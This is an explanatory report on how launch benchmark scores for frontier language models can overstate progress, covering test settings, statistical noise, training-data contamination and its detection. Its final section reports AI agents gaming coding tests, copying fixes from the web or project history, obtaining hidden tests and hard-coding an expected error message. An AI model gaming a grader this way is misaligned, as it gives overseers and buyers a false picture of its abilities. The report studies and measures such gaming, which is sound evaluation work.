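# Benchmark gaming and the gap between reported and real capability gains in frontier AI releases

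## What a launch benchmark score is and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run many benchmarks before they release a new model. They publish the results, or launch scores, in a launch post, usually in a table that compares the new model with its predecessor and rivals. Readers tend to take a launch score as a measure of what the model can do, and the difference between two launch scores as a measure of progress.

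*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces benchmark testing to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began judging AI systems by their accuracy on data kept apart from the training data. Such a result supports a claim about similar data, but researchers soon made broader claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) criticised researchers for treating results on a few influential tests, including the image test ImageNet, as progress towards general abilities such as "visual understanding". Kearns points out that someone who wants help with a tax return cares whether a model can do mathematics, not how it did on a particular mathematics test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the fit between a measurement and the trait it is supposed to measure.

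### One score from start to finish

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the launch post, Anthropic called Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". On one of those benchmarks, a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model that Anthropic offered to the general public, scored 69.2%. Anthropic described the test settings in the system card, a long technical document published alongside the post.

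The 80% is a score on SWE-bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks. The tasks come from actively maintained software projects and often require changes to several files. For each task, the model receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code.

A launch score can also partly reflect another model's work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When these detect a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead. On SWE-bench Pro, this lowered Fable 5's score by at most a fraction of a point. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% to Mythos 5's 88.0%. Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. The distinction between the models is easy to miss. The Decoder, a technology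 news site, reported 80.3% as Fable 5's result. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting under the Fable 5 name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model under two names.

A language model by itself only produces output. To edit files and run programs, it needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory during the test and carries out its actions. Harnesses also have faults. Anthropic changed the harness it used for Terminal-Bench because, at a high setting, the old one ran into 2.7 times more timeouts than the new one.

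Reasoning effort sets how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. Anthropic's standard configuration was maximum effort. Customers pay for that computation, so they may well choose a lower setting.

Anthropic also ran the test five times and averaged the results, which estimates pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Some developers report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts, which can be much higher. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score about 50% at pass@1 and 97% at pass@5.

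Finally, a grader scores each answer. For SWE-bench Pro, the grader is a program that runs automated tests on the changed code. Essays and research reports need a person or another model to grade them. On DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, Anthropic notes that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank.

Five runs of 731 tasks produce 3,655 pass-or-fail results, which the launch post reduces to one number next to a model's name. But that number reflects both the model and the setup used to test it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has three scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own machines and got 83%. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5.5 gets 83.4%. Anthropic used this last figure, the most favourable to OpenAI,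 in its comparison table.

A two-point difference matters little when a model leads by ten points, but launch tables often compare models run with different settings. Anthropic takes most of its rivals' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) points out that the newer Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at its second-highest effort setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. One remedy is to include the configuration in the model's name. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the label "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)" and lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task.

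### Who relies on launch scores

Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that benchmark scores appear in company press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings. Buyers use them to choose a model, and a buyer who looks only at the score can overpay. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort got nearly the same score but cost $12.82 per task, even though its price per word is half of Fable's. Kearns attributes much of the AI investment boom to faith in scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add data and computation. For investors, rising scores are the most visible sign that this spending is producing results.

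Rival developers also need the scores to see what they have to beat, and the results can redirect the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a DARPA language benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and how a neural network's win on ImageNet in 2012 ended it.

The developers' own safety frameworks also depend on test results, though seldom on the scores in the launch table. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests each model against thresholds for catastrophic risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one, and it set the safeguards accordingly. Testing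 that understates a dangerous model's abilities leads to weak safeguards, while testing that overstates them leads to safeguards that block biologists doing legitimate work. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to basing any public oversight on benchmarks because they fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

Most criticism of launch scores concerns overstatement, which can cause harm if, in Kearns's example, hospitals or patients rely on a medical system before it is ready. Scores can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic found that hidden tests in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, were written around one solution and failed equally valid work by Fable 5.1. Such errors can lead buyers to pass over a good model and governments to plan for slower change than will occur.

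### The re-run gap, the clean-test gap and the transfer gap

Suppose a hypothetical developer publishes scores for its new model, Larch 2, and its predecessor, Larch 1, on a public coding benchmark. An outside laboratory then runs the same benchmark on both models with its own harness. It repeats the run after removing leaked answers, such as copies of the original human fixes that a model could find in the project files. Finally, it writes new tasks of the same kind and tests both models on them.

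| Measurement | Larch 1 | Larch 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch score | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| Outside re-run of the same test | 64% | 76% | 12 points |
| Outside re-run with leaked answers out of reach | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| New tasks of the same kind | 45% | 52% | 7 points |

The re-run gap is the launch score minus the score an outside party gets on the same test. For Larch 2 it is 80 minus 76, or 4 points. The gap may come from a weaker harness at the outside laboratory as easily as from a developer's harness that inflates the score.

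The clean-test gap is a model's ordinary score minus its score when it cannot access leaked answers. Here the gap is 76 minus 70, or 6 points. Both scores come from the same laboratory and harness, so only access to the leaked answers differs.

The transfer gap is the gain on a known test minus the gain on new tests or real work of the same kind. Larch 2 gained 12 points on the known benchmark and 7 on the new tasks, so its transfer gap is 5 points. The low scores on the new tasks (45% and 52%) are not evidence of anything by themselves, since the new tasks may simply be harder. Because tests can differ in difficulty, a point on one is not worth exactly a point on another, which makes the transfer gap the roughest of these measures.

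### An inflated score and an inflated gain

Larch 2's launch score is 10 points higher than its score in a clean outside run. Its advertised 12-point gain over Larch 1 is still accurate, because Larch 1's launch score was also 10 points too high. If Larch 1 had instead scored 63% with the leaked answers removed, the clean gain would be only 7 points, and the other 5 would have come from the leak.

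Esposito and Zhang give a simple model of a score that makes the rule exact:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score and q the true quality of the model. The term ξ is systematic bias, for example from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The last term is random noise ε divided by the validity B of the benchmark, so that a worn-out benchmark gives noisier scores. Subtract the old model's score from the new one's and the result is

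s₂ − s₁ = (q₂ − q₁) + (ξ₂ − ξ₁) + noise.

A bias that is the same for both models cancels out when their scores are compared, so, noise aside, a gain is inflated only if the bias grew from the old model to the new one. Showing that a new model had seen some test questions is therefore not enough to show that its progress is fake; we also need to know how many its predecessor had seen.

The error can also shrink, and then the launch table understates the progress. A test also understates progress when models already answer nearly all of its questions correctly. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, which leaves its successors less than 6 points to gain however much they improve. Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to drop it.

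### Telling noise from a gap

Even an unbiased score would come out somewhat differently on another set of tasks of the same kind. The standard error estimates by how much:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of tasks. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and a score of 85%, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. For 731 tasks at 80%, the size and roughly the score of the SWE-bench Pro example, the result is about 1.5 points. As a rule of thumb, the true value lies within two standard errors of the score 95% of the time, so within about 5 points on GPQA Diamond and 3 on SWE-bench Pro.

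The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. Fable 5's lead of 10.8 points over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 81.2%, 1.2 points more than Fable 5. That difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the improvement may be real or due to chance. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise, because both faced the same tasks, but that can't be done from their average scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark validity, recommends using statistical methods to compare models.

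Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding new tasks does. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, for 700 trials in total. With 700 separate tasks, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points, because a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either almost always or almost never, and further attempts at those add little information. The gain on this benchmark was still far larger than noise would explain, with Fable 5 scoring 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scoring 52.6%.

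A gap between a launch score and an outside re-run calls for the same caution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for its model Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard had 51.8% and 44.5%. Anthropic's score was 0.5 points higher for Opus 5 and 2.5 points lower for Fable 5, and its standard errors alone were up to 2 points, so neither difference is evidence that its set-up inflated the scores.

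### Gaming, optimisation and honest error

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Moresapien's *Goodhart's Law* credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who generalised economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy. Acemoglu (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, arguing that AI training relentlessly optimises for imperfect metrics, including benchmarks.

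A benchmark score can mislead even when nobody cheats. Deliberate gaming means that a developer knowingly obtains a score the released model has not earned, for instance by training on the test questions, and presents it as a fair result. Far more often, developers optimise within the rules by picking the best harness, setting effort to maximum and training on problems that resemble the test. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field has a much clearer playbook for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. Such optimisation often improves the model as well, so it is hard to say where it stops being legitimate. Disclosure solves much of this problem, because readers can discount a score obtained at maximum effort if the developer reports the effort setting.

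Honest errors are also common. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that was not yet in place when the company ran the published tests. A mistake like this can raise or lower a score by as much as gaming can. The size of an error is therefore poor evidence of intent, and an accusation of gaming needs separate evidence of what the developer knew when it published the score.

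## Training on test questions and on close imitations of them

A model trained on a test question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers have long treated training on test data as a clear violation, but language models learn from so much text that it can happen by accident. Test questions can enter the data at either of two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and exercises to turn the model into a useful assistant.

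### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through web scraping. Most well-known benchmarks are on the public web, questions and answers together, and the programs that collect web pages for training pick them up. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several other routes: blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, paraphrases and translations, question-and-answer collections for post-training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score.

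The coding tasks in the SWE-bench family come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, so the answers were online before the tests existed. OpenAI notes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many developers train on these same projects. They may be training on the answers without using the benchmark's own files. Release notes and online discussions spread the same information. Testing can also expose the questions, because a company can log those that an outside tester sends to its servers.

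None of this requires a decision to cheat, as Heiner, of the data company Surge, pointed out in a 2026 conference talk. He added that keeping test material out of training data takes active effort (AI Engineer, 2026).

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on test questions, because most companies keep their training data secret. Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, is an exception. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the data for one post-training stage. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the error. The contamination was probably accidental, since the team itself published the data that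 revealed it.

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that are harder to spot because they pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same thing. Any large collection of code will contain that exercise, even if no test questions leaked, so the 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how common its problems are.

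To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies or rewordings of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, each kind of duplicate added about 20 points, and scores rose as much on the other half as on the trained-on half. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the trained-on half and 2 on the other, while rewordings added 9 and 7. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the model had improved more at the particular test than at the underlying skill.

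Those runs used far more duplicates than real training data would contain. In another experiment, the team mixed in rewordings at 4 items in 10,000, the rate it estimated for real data. Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. That is a large gain from so few rewordings, but I would not assume it would be the same size on other benchmarks.

The search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data, so the realistic rate came from other tests. The related benchmark used as a check on MuSR was also so hard for Olmo 3 that it could hardly have shown an improvement. The model scored 28% on it, and guessing would score about 24%.

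### Practising on similar tasks

A developer can train a model for a test without putting any of the test questions in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Some developers, including those of the early Qwen models, have added question-and-answer exercises to pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their data to look more like question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mix partly based on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than malpractice.

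*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for openly targeting benchmarks. It scores a sample of web documents by how closely each resembles a benchmark example, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to the whole collection, so that developers can train on the closest matches. The top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the test examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so the method selects relevant text more than leaked questions.

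To find out how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe these practices, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, cₑ is the level of (log) compute below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The important term, θ, is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

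The team then fine-tuned every model (gave it a short extra round of training) on the same exercises and measured the lead again. As a check, it fine-tuned one copy of each older model and compared it with a copy that had not been fine-tuned.

| Average lead, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
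| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone can therefore produce a lead as large as the newer models' lead, and giving models equal practice removes it. Memorised answers probably don't explain the lead, because it depended on the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which picks the answer the model rates the most probable continuation. A lead appeared when the team presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

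The newer models had practised more than the older ones, so this is evidence that the gain between them was inflated, as well as the scores. The models studied are now old and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in 2026 could be quite different. The practice had some value, because a model that knows the format is more useful to someone who wants multiple-choice questions answered.

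### Searching for copied text

A text overlap search finds passages that appear in both the training data and the test questions, so that the developer can delete them. GPT-3's filter looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch copied files but miss rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

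Developers can also search by meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matches, near matches and a judgement of meaning. This is manageable for a small set of tasks but much harder for a whole pretraining collection. Judgements of meaning can also be wrong. The model Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which people had found that one problem contained the other.

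Outsiders without access to a model's training data can only search the web for test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. But a page on the web may never have entered a given model's training data, so the 13.8% shows only how many questions could have been in it. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the size of the effect depends on an assumed number.

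Marker strings, also called canary strings, make the search easier. The creator of a benchmark puts a unique, meaningless string in every file so that developers can discard any document that contains it. If a model can produce the string, it was probably trained on a marked document. The method fails if developers don't apply the filter or if someone copies a question without the marker. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for marker strings and password-protecting published test files.

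### Rewritten questions

Testers can also reword public questions without changing the answers. If accuracy falls sharply, the model may have relied on familiar wording. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and tested six older models on the originals and the rewrites. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key terms indirectly.

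Rewriting a question can make it harder or easier. If the rewrite describes something indirectly, the model must first work out what is being described. GPT-4o scored almost 9 points higher on the paraphrases, which it had written itself, than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests a fault in the test setup.

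*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same 80 problems in different programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript but at most 11% in deliberately strange languages such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. This gap shows that the models depend on familiar languages, but it isn't evidence that they had memorised the problems, because an expert Python programmer would probably struggle with Whitespace too.

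*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate audit that uses damaged questions. Each model plays two roles: a "router" reads the question and passes it on, and a "worker" answers from the router's message alone. In the clean condition, one router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant text, and the worker receives all their messages combined. Noise should lower the score or leave it about the same. If the score rises, Song and colleagues argue, the fragments have probably led the model to recall the original question.

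The test covered 12 models and 100 questions from a public benchmark. Five of the models beat their clean score with one noisy router, 10 did with eight routers, and 8 did with nine routers. Across all models, the number of answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 112 with one router to 180 with nine, while the number that changed from right to wrong fell from 150 to 116.

Memory is only one possible explanation. Nine routers that each drop a different part of a question may together preserve more of it than a single router meant to preserve all of it. The audit also counts any lead over the clean score, however small. Seed-1.6-Flash beat its clean score in four settings, by one question each time. Some results look like technical failures. Qwen3.5-122B answered 39 questions correctly in the clean condition, none with three to seven routers, and 54 with eight. Qwen3.5-35B answered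 16 correctly in the clean condition and 42 with nine routers. These two models account for 37 of the 64 net improvements at nine routers. Unpublished questions would be a good control because the models could not have memorized them, but Song and colleagues used only the public benchmark.

### Twin tests

Testers can avoid the problems of rewriting old questions by creating new ones of the same kind. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap between a model's scores on them indicates how much its score on the old set depends on having seen those questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of questions designed to match GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and in several model families nearly every size and version did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text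 tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that contamination is one cause.

The strongest models showed little or no gap. Even the families with the largest gaps could solve many of the new problems, so memorised answers explained only part of their scores.

Later work has shown limits to what a small gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores can prove. GSM1k has the same format and kind of problem as GSM8K, so a model trained on similar problems will do better on both, and the gap will stay small. A twin test could therefore miss the 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on GSM8K. It could also miss some outright contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on exact copies of half of MuSR, its score on the unseen half improved just as much. The 2024 GSM1k result is good evidence that the leading models of the time weren't reproducing memorised GSM8K answers,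 but it can't rule out heavy training on similar problems.

### Asking a model to recite the test

Some testers look for memorised questions directly. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply its text. On average, the models reproduced the option exactly 14.2% of the time. By a looser measure, which included partial matches and guessing a missing word in the question, the models showed signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions. That figure is much less convincing, because a fluent reader can often fill in a missing word without having seen the sentence before.

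In February 2026, OpenAI reported the results of a larger probe of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks it had published in August 2024. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

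For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received the task's number and description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from each model. It could adapt the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply as it went. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

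Each of the three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the two lines of code that the original fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task number and a short account of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and function and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word.
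- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It supplied details of the description, the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

The Gemini example is the strongest, because a model can't infer anything from a bare number. A good programmer could have written GPT-5.2's two lines from the hint, and GPT-5.2 put them in a different place from the original fix. The code Opus quoted was in Astropy until the fix deleted it, so Opus could have learned it from the library without seeing the benchmark. A useful control is to compare a model's recall of test items with its recall of other text from the same projects. According to AI Engineer, Surge made this comparison in its own investigation of SWE-bench Verified.

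The examples leave little doubt that all three models had been trained on some of this material, but they don't show how many points it added. OpenAI did not publish a count of the tasks that each model could recite. GPT-5 also had the solution and many chances to elicit it from them, whereas the ordinary test includes no such prompting. Remembering a task adds nothing to a model's score if it could have solved the task anyway, but a model may also benefit from material that it cannot recite. To measure the effect, a developer would need to train a second version of the model without the material, or at least compare exposed and unexposed tasks of equal difficulty.

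OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because some of the benchmark's flawed tests require details that the problem description leaves out. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes were due to this exposure, they would account for 6.2 points of its score.

OpenAI also concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But OpenAI probed only one model from each company, so it could not show whether newer models had benefited more from exposure than their predecessors. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder traces of exposure and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

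### Score jumps after a test's publication

A model released before a test was published can't have trained on it. If later models do unexpectedly well on that test, contamination is a possible reason. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for such a jump on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They used MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, to predict how well each model should do:

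logit(y) = α + β · logit(m) + γP + ε.

Here y is a model's score on AIME 2025 and m is its score on MATH-500. P is 1 for models released after February 6, 2025, when the competition problems appeared, and 0 for earlier ones. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to change. A positive γ means later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. If γ were 0.4, a later model with an expected score of 50% would get about 60%.

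Across 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, the estimated jump, γ, was positive, but if there were no real jump, chance would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflation but could not rule out a modest effect. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so individual scores are noisy.

The method can also miss contamination or suggest it where there is none. MATH-500 was public before any of these models came out. If later models had seen more of it, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, and a real jump would be harder to see. Practice on competition problems in general could raise both scores without the method detecting it. But later models may simply have become better at hard competition problems, which would look like contamination.

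### Hardt's case for equal preparation and for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and co-author of the study of 56 models, has made the fullest case that unequal preparation distorts comparisons. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he writes that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". Someone choosing between two students might prefer the more able one who had prepared less, and would then have to adjust their exam results for preparation. Since nobody can undo a model's training, Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training before the test.

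Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the effect of equal preparation on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on roughly 76% of model pairs. After equal preparation, the average was 0.76, or roughly 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

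Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the data used for the extra training. Their alternative method needs only one question with a known answer. The model trains first on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its response matches the answer it gives most often.

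Specially trained versions of a mathematics model had a reported average lead of 27 points over the original, but with this method the lead almost vanished. The models did nearly as well on a half of the test that Wang and Heckel had kept back, so they had not just memorised the practice questions. But models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, so some of the reported progress was more than familiarity with the task.

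Hardt also argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The order of the models carried over between datasets, even though their accuracies did not. A buyer who wants the best available model could therefore rely on a benchmark's ranking even if its percentages meant little.

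Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes a benchmark's ranking of models from the level of their scores, but warns that the ranking also needs evidence before it can be trusted. For language models as released, that evidence is weak. In the image experiments, all the designs learned from the same training data, whereas language model developers choose their own. The average τ of 0.52 shows how much the order can then change from test to test, and rankings often differed even between benchmarks in the same field. Wang and Heckel found that rankings on GSM8K already matched those on a close variant with a similar format, but differed sharply from those on MathQA, another mathematics test. Hardt himself accepts that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to rankings that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

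Giving models the same further training before testing them restores much of the agreement, but the main study showed this only for models of up to 14 billion parameters and mostly on multiple-choice tests. Unlike a launch table, this method measures how good a model could become after further training. That matters to a company that plans to adapt a model, but most customers use one as released. Outsiders usually can't give the leading closed models the same training, because the developers do not release the weights.

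## Finding the answer while taking the test

A model that never saw a test question in training may still be able to look up the answer during the test. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are models that work through a harness over many steps, and give them a command line and sometimes internet access. Answer retrieval means using these tools to find an existing solution instead of working one out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes this from training data contamination because it can happen even on a benchmark released after the model.

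### Why fixed bugs are easy to look up

SWE-bench's creators turn a fixed bug into a task by resetting the project's code to its state before the fix. The projects use Git, which stores each saved change to the code as a commit with a description. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, resetting a project does not delete the later commits. Unless the creators remove them separately, the agent's copy of the project still has the fix in its history.

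Agents' other main source of answers is the web. A project's public page usually shows the fix, later releases of the software contain it, and some sites republish benchmark tasks with their solutions. Test creators also leave answers behind by accident. CAISI discovered that agents working on one task in Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, had found the solution in a configuration file.

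IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, drew several days of attention for beating much larger competitors on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon then noticed that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including later commits, and that the model had read existing fixes. A configuration error apparently caused the leak.

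### Cursor's study of Claude Opus 4.8

In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published a study of answer retrieval by leading models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company had an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. "Reward hacking" means earning credit from a grader without doing the task as intended. The auditor saw the task description and the full record of the agent's steps, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Opus found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and took it from the project's stored history in 9%.

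One agent went further and found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. In a task about jq, a data-processing tool, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the version installed on the test machine, which already included the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and looked for the solution.

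Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked the internet, except for an approved list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain uses these results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. The company therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though it also published the unfavorable result for its own model.

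Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. If it retrieved 63% of its successes, those account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points.

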